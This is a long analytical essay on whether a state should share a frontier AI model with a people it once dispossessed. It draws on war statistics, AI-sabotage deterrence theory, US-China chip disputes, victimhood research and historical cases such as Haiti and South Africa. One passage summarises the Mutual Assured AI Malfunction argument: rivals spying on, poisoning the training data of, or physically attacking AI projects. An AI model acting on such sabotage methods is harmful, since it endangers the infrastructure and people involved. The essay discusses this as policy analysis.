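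Arreguín-Toft attributes much of this to strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, such as with conventional armies, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they fought in opposite ways, for instance if guerrillas avoided battle with a conventional army, the weaker side won 63% of the time. In many of these conflicts, the weaker side won by outlasting an invader that had less at stake and could go home.

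The coastal cabinet should not assume its own chance is 29%. A weak state that expects to lose often gives in without fighting, so the weak states that do fight probably have better prospects than most. Guerrilla war would also suit the hills better than a coast whose people live in cities within range of missiles.

The usual measures of strength are poor predictors of how a dispute will end. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), by Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel, tested the standard measure, which combines population, urban population, steel production, energy use, military spending and the number of soldiers. Each side's share of the total predicted the outcome of military disputes barely better than guessing. A machine-learning model trained on the same data did about ten times better, so the data contain useful information that a simple ratio loses. But most of these disputes ended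 in stalemate, well short of war, so the finding applies more to confrontations than to invasions.

A coast facing a stronger hill army is therefore less certain to lose than a count of soldiers suggests, but a war could ruin it even if it survived. Finland refused Stalin's demands in 1939, held off a far larger army for more than three months and kept its independence. But it lost about 25,000 soldiers and a tenth of its territory, much more land than Stalin had asked for. Finland might have lost even more by giving way. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let Soviet troops use bases on their land that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next summer.

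The table applies the cabinet's rule to show how much it matters who would win. It gives the chance of misuse below which the coast should transfer the model, with every other value as in the basic example.

| Chance that the coast loses the war | If the chance of war is 5% | If the chance of war is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.25% | 12% |
| 40% | 9.25% | 16% |
| 100% | 10.75% | 22% |

If war is unlikely, the threshold differs by only 2.5 percentage points between certain defeat and certain victory. If war is fairly likely, it differs by ten points. Even then, certain victory does not remove the case for a transfer, because the coast would still suffer 300 units of harm in a war it won. The defence minister would do better to study whether war would come than who would win it.

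### Whether rivals would sabotage an AI leader

Japan and the hill government might fight because a refusal holds them back. Some writers on AI instead expect an attack because the holder has pulled too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state that came close to dominating the world with AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

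Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival would be in danger whether or not the leader kept control of a superintelligence. A leader in control could dictate terms to everybody else, and a leader that lost control would put everybody at risk. A rival would start by spying on the project. It might then corrupt the training data or make chips fail, and later openly attack cooling systems and power plants. If none of that worked, it might fire missiles at the data centres. They think the leader could not prevent all this. Building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

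They consider this the default between the AI powers, with no treaty needed, and expect it to discourage anyone from trying for a monopoly. To keep it from leading to a wider war, they recommend that states agree on what each step of escalation means, improve their cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so a rival can tell a dangerous project from one that serves ordinary customers.

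If they are right, the coast should worry less about refusing the hill government than about what it does with its own model afterwards. Racing towards superintelligence would invite sabotage even if the hill government had never asked for anything.

The threat may not work as described. A training run that leads to dominance would be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, because it may look much like the run before it. A rival could therefore strike at a harmless project or wait until it was too late. Inspections would help, but a data centre that serves customers in the morning can train a dangerous model at night. If capabilities grow gradually, the rival also faces the holder's problem in Fearon's game, where no single step is worth a war.

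Sabotage may not achieve much either. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Iran replaced them and went on enriching. An AI developer could likewise restore a model from a backup, and its researchers would still know how they had built it.

The most serious objection is that a state whose data centres are attacked may hit back, and the states likely to lead in AI have nuclear weapons. A rival that understands this may never carry out its threat to attack, so the threat may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation.

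A rival would run such a risk only if it believed the leader was about to gain overwhelming power. The IAPS study of deterrence doubted that China expects this. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that such power may be impossible to obtain, because the leader would have to be able to limit the damage from nuclear retaliation. They report wide disagreement about how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks among those who think it most likely.

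### How a leader could reassure the rest

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could show that it would not use such power to threaten another country's survival. This restraint could reduce the risk of war, w, without a transfer of the model.

A leader that acts moderately today might act differently once nobody could resist it, and a moderate government might give way to an aggressive one. Promises of restraint are therefore weak evidence of how a state will act later, and so are many substantial concessions. In Kydd's model, a large concession reassures the other side because an aggressive state would not make it. But an aggressive coast that expected total dominance next year would withdraw its missiles this year if that kept the hill army from attacking until then.

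Punishing a broken promise works better in principle than making a sacrifice in advance. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader who broke a public promise to gain an advantage over an adversary, and allies who objected would have little hold over a country that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States instead put something valuable at risk. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It would need to keep a very large number of chips there, because even a heavy loss may look small next to world dominance. If the United States were powerful enough, it might also take the chips back by force.

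The leader could also try to make the attack technically impossible by building models that refuse to help with it, or weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. Even if someone did, a rival would need proof that the United States had no secret model without the restriction, and that the approved models would not help build an unrestricted successor.

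Patell and Guest also propose steps to take now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. None of these steps would reassure a frightened rival by itself, and some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might make a rival think that the United States was about to have some.

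Reassuring a rival is easier if the rival is unsure whether anyone will gain overwhelming power. Suppose the hill government thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give such power, a 50% chance that the coast will get it if it can, and a 50% chance that the coast would then use it to destroy the hill government. The total chance of destruction is 12.5%. If the hill government would attack only when that total is above 10%, the coast needs to lower the third estimate to 40%. If the hill government were certain that AI can give overwhelming power and that the coast will get it, the coast would have to lower the third estimate to 10%. Reassurance may therefore be most useful early, while rivals still doubt that anyone will dominate.

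Patell and Guest write about the United States as a leader with some reputation to protect. The coast drove the hill people from their valleys, so its promises of restraint would at first be much less credible.

### How China has answered American controls

China has responded to American technology controls with trade restrictions, protests and talks. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls. Manufacturers use these minerals in semiconductors and military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2025, during the trade war over President Trump's tariffs, China restricted exports of rare earths, which helped make Washington back down. Trump and President Xi Jinping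 agreed to a truce in South Korea that October, and China suspended the minerals ban for a year.

In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures". In the same statement, the ministry said it hoped the United States would make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue.

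China followed the same pattern after the United States announced its controls on rented chips on 16 November. The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On 18 November Xi broke nearly fifty years of precedent by meeting Trump at Shenzhen airport, and they held their third summit of the year the day after. The Chinese account described the talks as positive and promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. One economist quoted there said Beijing needed to stop the escalation of controls, and that reviving its own limits on rare earths would wreck the truce.

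In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed a more specific result, an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He did not explain how either side would check this. An emergency channel for AI incidents, which the two governments had discussed in September, was still not working just before the summit, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*.

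On 24 November China extended the suspension of its minerals ban, but only until 27 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China's ban on sales to the American military stayed in force. Washington then announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and on 30 November China restricted exports of certain advanced robots to all countries. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that Washington warned it could double the tariff if trade talks collapsed. On 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain". Trump and Xi still planned to meet again in Miami that month, before the truce expires on 10 January.

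China has lived with more than four years of chip controls without going to war over them. This is evidence of how governments respond to limited refusals, but weak evidence of how they would respond to a refusal that threatens their survival. Japan lost nearly all its imported oil in 1941, whereas the November rule targets rented computing, which the Institute for Progress estimates was just under a quarter of China's supply. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, and Bessent says it has ordered few. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips.

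China can also hurt the United States without fighting, by withholding minerals that American factories need. The hill government has missiles but no such minerals, so it might respond to a refusal sooner and more violently. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them would do far more harm than a war over most refusals.

The Chinese government's conduct in late 2026 gives no sign that it believed American AI would soon leave it defenceless. It might respond quite differently if it came to believe this, and nobody has yet seen how a nuclear power behaves when it holds such a belief.

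## Whether a group that has been wronged can be trusted

Unlike most groups that ask for the model, the hill people have a reason to hate the coast, which took their land. The minister who wants to refuse sees this grievance as a sign that they are dangerous, while the envoys think it means the coast owes them the model. The cabinet can accept that the coast did wrong and still doubt both conclusions.

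### Revenge, redress and repeating the wrong

People arguing about the valleys tend to treat three separate claims as one: that the hill people want revenge, that they have a right to redress, and that refusing them the model would repeat the original wrong. The strength of a movement's claim to its land doesn't show whether the movement is peaceful or vengeful. Only the desire for revenge affects m_T, the chance that the hill government would misuse the model.

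A right to redress does not settle which remedy the coast owes. The United Nations General Assembly's 2005 principles on reparation list five kinds: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction (which includes public apologies) and guarantees that the wrong will not happen again. The coast could return the valleys, pay for them, build hospitals or open its archives. The best argument for including the model is that it would help prevent a repeat of the wrong, since a people who can protect their own networks are harder to drive out a second time. But that argument supports giving them defensive tools, and a frontier model can also be used to attack others.

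Whether refusal repeats the wrong depends on why the coast refuses. The ministers could consider how they would answer the same request from an equally well-armed people whom the coast had never harmed. If they would refuse that people too, the expulsion is not their reason. If they would agree, the hill people have lost their land and are now being refused because the theft counts as evidence against them. The extra danger may still be real, but the coast helped to create it, which strengthens the case for redress in some safer form.

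### What the holder's fear proves

The coast gains from believing that the hill government is dangerous, because the belief justifies keeping both the model and the valleys. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% estimate that the hill government is dangerous. The coastal ministers would sound the alarm with 90% probability if it were, but also with 80% probability if it were harmless, because the alarm suits them either way. Hearing it should raise the outsider's estimate only to

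0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 22%

A mediator with nothing to gain might sound a false alarm only 20% of the time, so the same warning from the mediator would raise the estimate to 53%.

So the ministers' fear, like the envoys' assurances, is weak evidence, though it may still be correct.

### Trust and moral repair

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his daily walk to set their clocks, but he would not have betrayed them by staying at home. In Baier's account, trusting people means depending on their good will and accepting that they could do harm. Inspections and staged access let the coast rely on the hill government without trusting it in this sense.

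Baier also proposed testing whether a relationship of trust is morally sound by asking if it would survive each side knowing why the other was counting on it. Suppose the coast counts on the hill government being too frightened to misbehave. If the hill government learned this, it would have a reason to arm itself until it no longer felt afraid. If the coast instead counts on the hill government wanting to keep its hospitals working, the coast can say so and lose nothing. Stimson's claim that trusting people makes them trustworthy leaves out the truster's reasons, which Baier considers very important.

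The American philosopher Margaret Urban Walker argues in *Moral Repair* (2006) that a serious wrong damages the victims' confidence that other people accept the rules that protect them. Restoring that confidence is first the wrongdoer's job, starting with admitting the wrong and making amends. On this account, the hill people have more reason to distrust the coast than the coast has to distrust them, because the coast has already done to them what it fears they might do to it. Walker's argument helps explain what the coast owes the hill people, but the coast can't use it to predict what a future hill government would do with a model that can help make a pathogen.

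### Whether feeling wronged makes people selfish

*Victim Entitlement to Behave Selfishly* (Zitek, Jordan and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which 104 Stanford students wrote about either a time when life had seemed unfair or a time when they were bored. A computer then asked each student to help with an extra task. Of those who wrote about unfairness, 60% agreed, compared with 81% of those who wrote about boredom. In a second experiment, with 111 students, recalling unfairness raised the average score for selfish intentions from 3.42 to 3.78 on a seven-point scale, but made no difference to how many sweets the students took from a shared bowl.

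The third experiment exposed people to unfair treatment during the study itself. All 144 participants, recruited online, missed a $3 prize in a letter-finding game, either because the program appeared to freeze or because one puzzle was too hard. They then proposed how to split $6 with an imagined opponent whom they had beaten seven times out of ten. Those who had lost because the program appeared to freeze claimed $3.93 on average, and those who had lost because of the hard puzzle claimed $3.64.

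People treated unfairly were angrier, but anger did not explain their selfishness. A feeling that they deserved good things explained it better. A hill government might therefore excuse itself from a rule because it thinks its people have suffered enough, even if it doesn't want to hurt anybody.

The differences were modest and barely statistically significant, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Zitek's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Feeling wronged leads to entitlement and selfishness*, also found that men became less helpful after bad luck in a fair lottery or die roll. Part of the effect may therefore come from losing, whether or not anyone is to blame, although everyone in the letter game lost the same prize.

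Research on a related claim suggests more caution. In *Does Competitive Winning Increase Subsequent Cheating?*, Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022) repeated an Israeli experiment in which the winners of a contest had cheated more afterwards, possibly because they felt entitled, but the winners in the new study were not significantly more likely to cheat. The researchers add in Medical Xpress (2022) that a sense of entitlement had no significant link with cheating in any condition.

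### Reminders of past victimhood

The psychologists Michael Wohl and Nyla Branscombe (2008) ran four experiments on how memories of past suffering affect guilt about present conduct. Jewish Canadians reminded of the Holocaust accepted less collective guilt for their group's harmful actions towards Palestinians than those not reminded, partly because the reminder made them more likely to blame the conflict on Palestinian terrorism. In a second experiment, Jewish participants accepted less guilt after a reminder of the Holocaust than after one of the Cambodian genocide, but non-Jewish participants showed no such difference. In the last two, Americans felt less guilt about the war in Iraq after reading about Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001 than after reading about another group's suffering.

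People felt less guilt about harming groups that had not committed the original crimes. Palestinians did not carry out the Holocaust, and Iraq did not attack Pearl Harbor. If people in the hills reacted the same way, a third people living nearby might be in as much danger as the coast. The American results also show that a powerful country can use its own past injuries to feel less guilt, so the coast might do the same.

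But the experiments measured guilt, not decisions to attack. *The Holocaust, the Socialization of Victimhood and Outgroup Political Attitudes in Israel* (Wayne, Damann and Fachter, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Jewish Israelis, half of them direct descendants of Holocaust survivors. A family history of persecution made little difference to attitudes towards other groups. The belief that Jews and Israelis as a people have been victims throughout history predicted intolerance better, and people held it whether or not their own families had suffered. The coast may therefore learn more about whether to trust the hill people from what their schools teach than from how many of their families lost a farm.

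Suffering can also make people more generous. Wayne and Zhukov (2022) surveyed Holocaust survivors in the United States, their descendants, other Jews and non-Jewish Americans, and found that survivors were the most willing to help refugees, followed by their descendants. *From Threat to Challenge*, a review of research on historical trauma, finds that such results are a small minority and often hold only under certain conditions. Most studies link a sense of victimhood to suspicion of outsiders and support for conflict.

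### Whether power makes victims readier to reconcile

The psychologists Nurit Shnabel and Arie Nadler proposed in 2008 that before they will reconcile, victims need to regain a sense of power and respect, while wrongdoers need to regain their standing as decent people. In one of their studies, participants imagined a dispute in which one employee took another's attractive job. Victims were more willing to reconcile after a message that acknowledged their abilities and importance, while wrongdoers responded better to a message of acceptance.

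Shnabel, Nadler and colleagues (2009) extended this to groups in *Promoting Reconciliation Through the Satisfaction of the Emotional Needs*. They asked 62 Israeli Jews and 60 Israeli Arabs about the killing of 43 Arab civilians by Israeli border police at Kefar Kasem in 1956. Everyone read two invented statements attributed to the other side, one affirming their people's right to independence and pride and the other expressing sympathy. On a five-point scale of willingness to reconcile, the Arab participants averaged 3.59 after the independence statement and 3.31 after the sympathetic one. The Jewish participants averaged 3.17 and 3.63.

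The 2008 result has replicated poorly. An early attempt failed, and some critics of that attempt blamed its materials. *Many Labs 5* (Baranski, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) then compared the workplace story with a new one about students, using data from eight sites. The effect partly reappeared, but only with the new story, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content from Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*. Schmelkin, Levine and colleagues tested 260 students at one of the eight sites and did not find the effect with either story (*The needs-based model of reconciliation*).

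A test outside the laboratory gave mixed results. Pesin-Michael, Ditlmann and Shnabel (2024), in *From the lab to the field and back*, questioned 143 people who had taken part in youth exchanges between Germany and Israel. Israelis who felt that the Germans had affirmed their people's strength and worth liked the programme and the Germans more. But Israelis who had felt accepted were more likely to stay in touch afterwards. One possible reason is that people can see themselves as victims in one setting and wrongdoers in another. In a further experiment with 293 Israeli Jews, participants' needs changed when they were thinking about the conflict with the Palestinians instead of the Holocaust.

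Even if the effect is real, it is little reason to hand over a model. The power in these studies was words of respect, which the coast can offer without giving up any weights. A statement from the coastal president affirming the hill people's right to govern themselves would be much closer to what Shnabel and colleagues tested than handing over a model would be.

### From students to armed groups

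The students risked almost nothing, and most were recalling or imagining the wrong. An armed movement has leaders who rose through a war, punishes members who disobey, and may decide on an attack for reasons that have little to do with how its people feel. Shnabel and colleagues also cite evidence that relations are more competitive between groups than between individuals, and that apologies which promote forgiveness between individuals failed to do so between groups.

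Relative effects also reveal little about absolute danger, which depends on a starting probability that no experiment on students can supply. Suppose a sense of grievance doubles the chance that a hill government attempts an attack, and an attempt with the model has a 60% chance of success. If the chance of an attempt rises from 5% to 10%, m_T rises from 3% to 6%, and the coast should still transfer the model in the basic example. If it rises from 10% to 20%, m_T rises from 6% to 12%, and the coast should refuse. The experiments can suggest mechanisms to look for, such as a belief that past suffering excuses present conduct, and the historical cases show what some wronged peoples did once they had power.

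### Jefferson's wolf

In an April 1820 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to John Holmes*, Jefferson compared American slavery to holding a wolf by the ear, dangerous both to hold and to let go. "Justice is in one scale, and self-preservation in the other," he wrote. He said losing the enslaved people as property would be a trifle to him, and he would support gradual emancipation if the freed people then left the country. He was still using the image in 1824, according to Monticello's *Wolf by the ear (Quotation)*. Decades earlier, in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he had predicted that "ten thousand recollections" of past injuries would make it impossible for free Black and white Americans to live together.

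Jefferson accepted that the people he enslaved had a right to freedom, but he let his fear of revenge decide what would happen to them. He also profited from acting on that fear. He enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed very few of them, and after his death in 1826 his estate sold about 130 people.

#### The British West Indies

Britain freed more than 600,000 people in its Caribbean colonies in August 1834, though most had to work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Parliament paid the empire's slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave the freed people nothing. Planters had predicted massacres, but none followed.

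The worst recent violence had come under slavery. In the Jamaican revolt of 1831–32, tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled and killed about 14 white people, and the authorities executed more than 300 of the rebels. Keeping people enslaved was therefore dangerous too, especially for the enslaved.

However, the freed people had few means of taking revenge. Britain kept troops on the islands, and in the early 1860s fewer than 2,000 of more than 400,000 Jamaicans could vote. In 1865 a protest at Morant Bay turned into a riot after militiamen fired on the crowd, and the rioters killed 18 people. The governor's troops then killed more than 400. The West Indian case refutes the claim that freed people inevitably massacre their former owners, but it can't show what the freed people would have done with an army.

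#### Haiti

In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, the enslaved did have an army. They rose in 1791, killed many planters, and won their freedom in 1793, which France confirmed for all its colonies the next year. By the end of the decade Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, commanded the colony's forces. He fought a brutal civil war against a rival general, but he also kept the colony formally French, invited white planters back, and made the former slaves continue working on plantations, now for a share of the crop.

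In 1802 Napoleon Bonaparte sent an army to retake control. The French seized Louverture and deported him to France, where he died in prison. News that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe then united most of the Black and mixed-race officers against the invasion. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804, and over the next few months its new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, had most of the remaining French inhabitants killed, probably 3,000 to 5,000 people.

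The massacre is what Jefferson feared, and most of the victims were civilians who could no longer threaten anyone. But it came ten years after emancipation and directly after France's war to restore slavery. During those ten years the former slaves remembered slavery and had the weapons for revenge, yet many planters lived safely among them under Louverture. Between 1800 and 1804, France tried to enslave them again. For the coastal cabinet, this means that m_T depends partly on what later coastal governments do, and today's ministers cannot bind those governments.

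### South Africa's bombs

South Africa's white government built six nuclear bombs in the late 1970s and 1980s. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to give up the bombs. Engineers took them apart, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk told the public about the programme only in March 1993. The first election open to all adults brought the African National Congress (ANC) and Nelson Mandela to power in April 1994.

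De Klerk said that the danger had passed. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent, the Soviet Union was in decline, and South Africa wanted to end its isolation. Many observers suspect that he also wanted to keep the bombs from an ANC government, which had friends in Libya and Cuba. The timing fits both explanations, since de Klerk formally ended the programme in February 1990, the same month he lifted the ban on the ANC. Officials also destroyed the technical records, which would have kept the designs from smugglers and white extremists as well as from the ANC.

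If fear of the ANC was a motive, the ANC's conduct in government did not justify it. The new government supported the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and signed a treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1996. It also inherited about 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs, and resisted American requests to give it up. The uranium has stayed under international inspection, and South Africa has not made it into weapons. This is a rare case of a wronged people receiving dangerous material from those who wronged them, though they received it under inspection and without the finished bombs.

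The new government did not take revenge on white South Africans either, even though redress was limited. Most victims who testified to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission received a single payment of 30,000 rand, and a government audit in 2017 found that white South Africans still owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals. The settlement gave each side a stake in the same institutions. De Klerk's party served in Mandela's first cabinet, white officials kept their jobs for several years, and the new army took in both the old government's soldiers and the ANC's fighters.

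### Taking former rebels into the army

A state that puts former rebels in its own army gives them weapons, training and knowledge of its defences. Integration can also reassure rebels who fear that the state will attack them once they disarm, and it gives them a wage. But *Rebel-Military Integration and Civil War Termination* (2008), by Katherine Glassmyer and Nicholas Sambanis, found no clear evidence that integration after civil wars made a return to war less likely. The paper attributes this mainly to badly designed agreements that governments only partly carried out.

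In Angola, for example, a 1991 peace agreement promised a single army, but the two sides had formed only a small part of it when the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi lost the election of September 1992. He still had most of his own troops, and went back to war. The comparison also has the same bias as the studies of nuclear help. Governments offer to integrate rebels into the army mostly when neither side has won, and those wars may be more likely to resume whatever the agreement says.

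Zimbabwe's first government after white rule attacked a black minority before it turned on white farmers. After independence in 1980, Robert Mugabe's government merged two rebel armies with the white government's forces and at first left most white farmers on their land. But it also formed a separate unit, the Fifth Brigade, trained by North Korea and drawn mainly from Mugabe's own fighters. Between 1983 and 1987, that brigade and other security forces killed as many as 20,000 people, most of them civilians from the Ndebele minority, which largely supported a rival party. The government turned on white farmers after 2000, when its supporters seized most of their land.

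A coastal cabinet that watches only for an attack on the coast would miss misuse against the hill government's other neighbours and its own minorities. If D, the harm that misuse would do, leaves out harm to these groups, the rule will favour a transfer too easily.

### India and the end of nuclear exclusion

India objected to the nuclear rules themselves, including its long exclusion from civilian nuclear trade. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called this system "nuclear apartheid". Under the 2008 agreement, India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection and kept its promise not to test. The United States persuaded the other main suppliers to trade with it. India kept its weapons and has still not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

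The remedy addressed India's complaint directly by restoring the access to nuclear trade that India said it had wrongly lost. India has not tested a bomb since 1998 and has become a closer partner of the United States. But both countries also wanted to balance China, which may explain their good relations better than gratitude does. India also already had the bomb, and it could not have threatened the United States much with reactor fuel.

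Critics warned that imported uranium would let India save its own for weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025, though it might have built many of them without the agreement. As in Zimbabwe, a neighbour (here Pakistan) has more reason to worry than the country that agreed to share.

### China's argument from past and present

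Chinese schools teach the period from the First Opium War (which began in 1839) to the Communist victory of 1949 as a century of humiliation by foreign powers. In *Never Forget National Humiliation* (2012), the political scientist Zheng Wang describes how the government expanded this teaching after the protests of 1989. Leaders often draw the lesson that a backward country will be attacked. On this view, American limits on chips look like another attempt by a stronger power to keep China weak.

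Recent Chinese statements about AI complain mostly about the present. On the Trivium China Podcast this autumn, Kendra Schaefer, who studies China's technology policy, said that China takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. The programme also describes a new Chinese argument that banning distillation would be an unfair trading practice and proof of American "technological hegemony".

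China suffered real wrongs during its "century of humiliation", including invasion and forced treaties, but Britain and Japan committed the worst of them. Even a strong claim against those two countries would not entitle China to American chips. Then as now, a stronger country is deciding what China may have, but the means are very different, since Britain used force to open Chinese ports and the United States is declining to sell. China's complaint about American hegemony doesn't depend on this history. It is stronger if the United States wants a lasting lead for its own sake, and weaker if it would lift the controls in return for limits that both sides could check.

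The history also doesn't show that China wants revenge. Wayne and colleagues found that a shared story of victimhood is associated with intolerance, but they studied only one country, and a government can use such a story to justify building its own chip industry as easily as to justify a war. American officials who cite Chinese resentment as a reason to keep the chips have an interest in that conclusion, as the coastal ministers did, because American companies and armed forces gain from it.

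### What the better outcomes had in common

| Case | Redress | Shared institutions | Means of revenge | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British West Indies after 1834 | Freedom, without land or compensation | Almost none | Few | No massacre of planters |
| Saint-Domingue under Louverture | Freedom | Black officers governing under the French flag | An army | Many planters returned safely |
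| Haiti in 1804 | France had tried to restore slavery | None | An army | A massacre of French inhabitants |
| South Africa after 1994 | The vote, but little land | Parliament, courts and army | Control of the state | No general revenge |
| Zimbabwe after 1980 | The vote, and little land before 2000 | A merged army, with one brigade outside it | Control of the state | Mass killing of a minority, then seizure of white farms |
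| India after 2008 | An end to nuclear exclusion | Inspections at civilian reactors | Nuclear weapons | No attack on the supplier, and a larger arsenal |

The West Indies may have stayed peaceful because the wronged group lacked the means to do serious harm, but Louverture, Mandela and the Indian government all had those means. Full redress doesn't explain the better outcomes either, because South Africans received little beyond political rights. Those rights may have mattered more than money because they removed the main injustice, but Zimbabweans also won the vote, and the outcome there was worse.

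The evidence for shared institutions is somewhat better. They gave the former enemies in South Africa something to lose, and Zimbabwe's worst killings involved a brigade that Mugabe had kept outside the merged army. Shnabel's *Examining the Round Table Talks From the Perspective of the Needs-Based Model* makes a compatible argument that in Poland's negotiated exit from communism in 1989, the opposition gained power and a voice while the communists recovered some moral standing. She adds that such an exchange works only if both sides expect more from compromise than from violence. That expectation may also explain why the two sides built shared institutions, so the institutions may be partly a sign of peace rather than its cause.

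Six cases are too few to settle the question, and six others might suggest a different answer. None of these cases involved a technology that a small faction could use to kill millions. Even if a group as a whole had given up revenge, a few members might still want it, and such a technology could let them act on their own.

The two Haitian cases are the closest we have to a controlled comparison, because the people, the wrong and the army were largely the same. The main difference was that France tried to take back what it had conceded. If the coast hosts the model, it will always be able to do something similar by withdrawing access, and the hill people would have reason to see any unexplained withdrawal as the start of a second expulsion. The two governments could require a jointly chosen auditor to confirm a breach before the coast cuts off the hospitals' access, while still letting the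 coast suspend dangerous accounts immediately.
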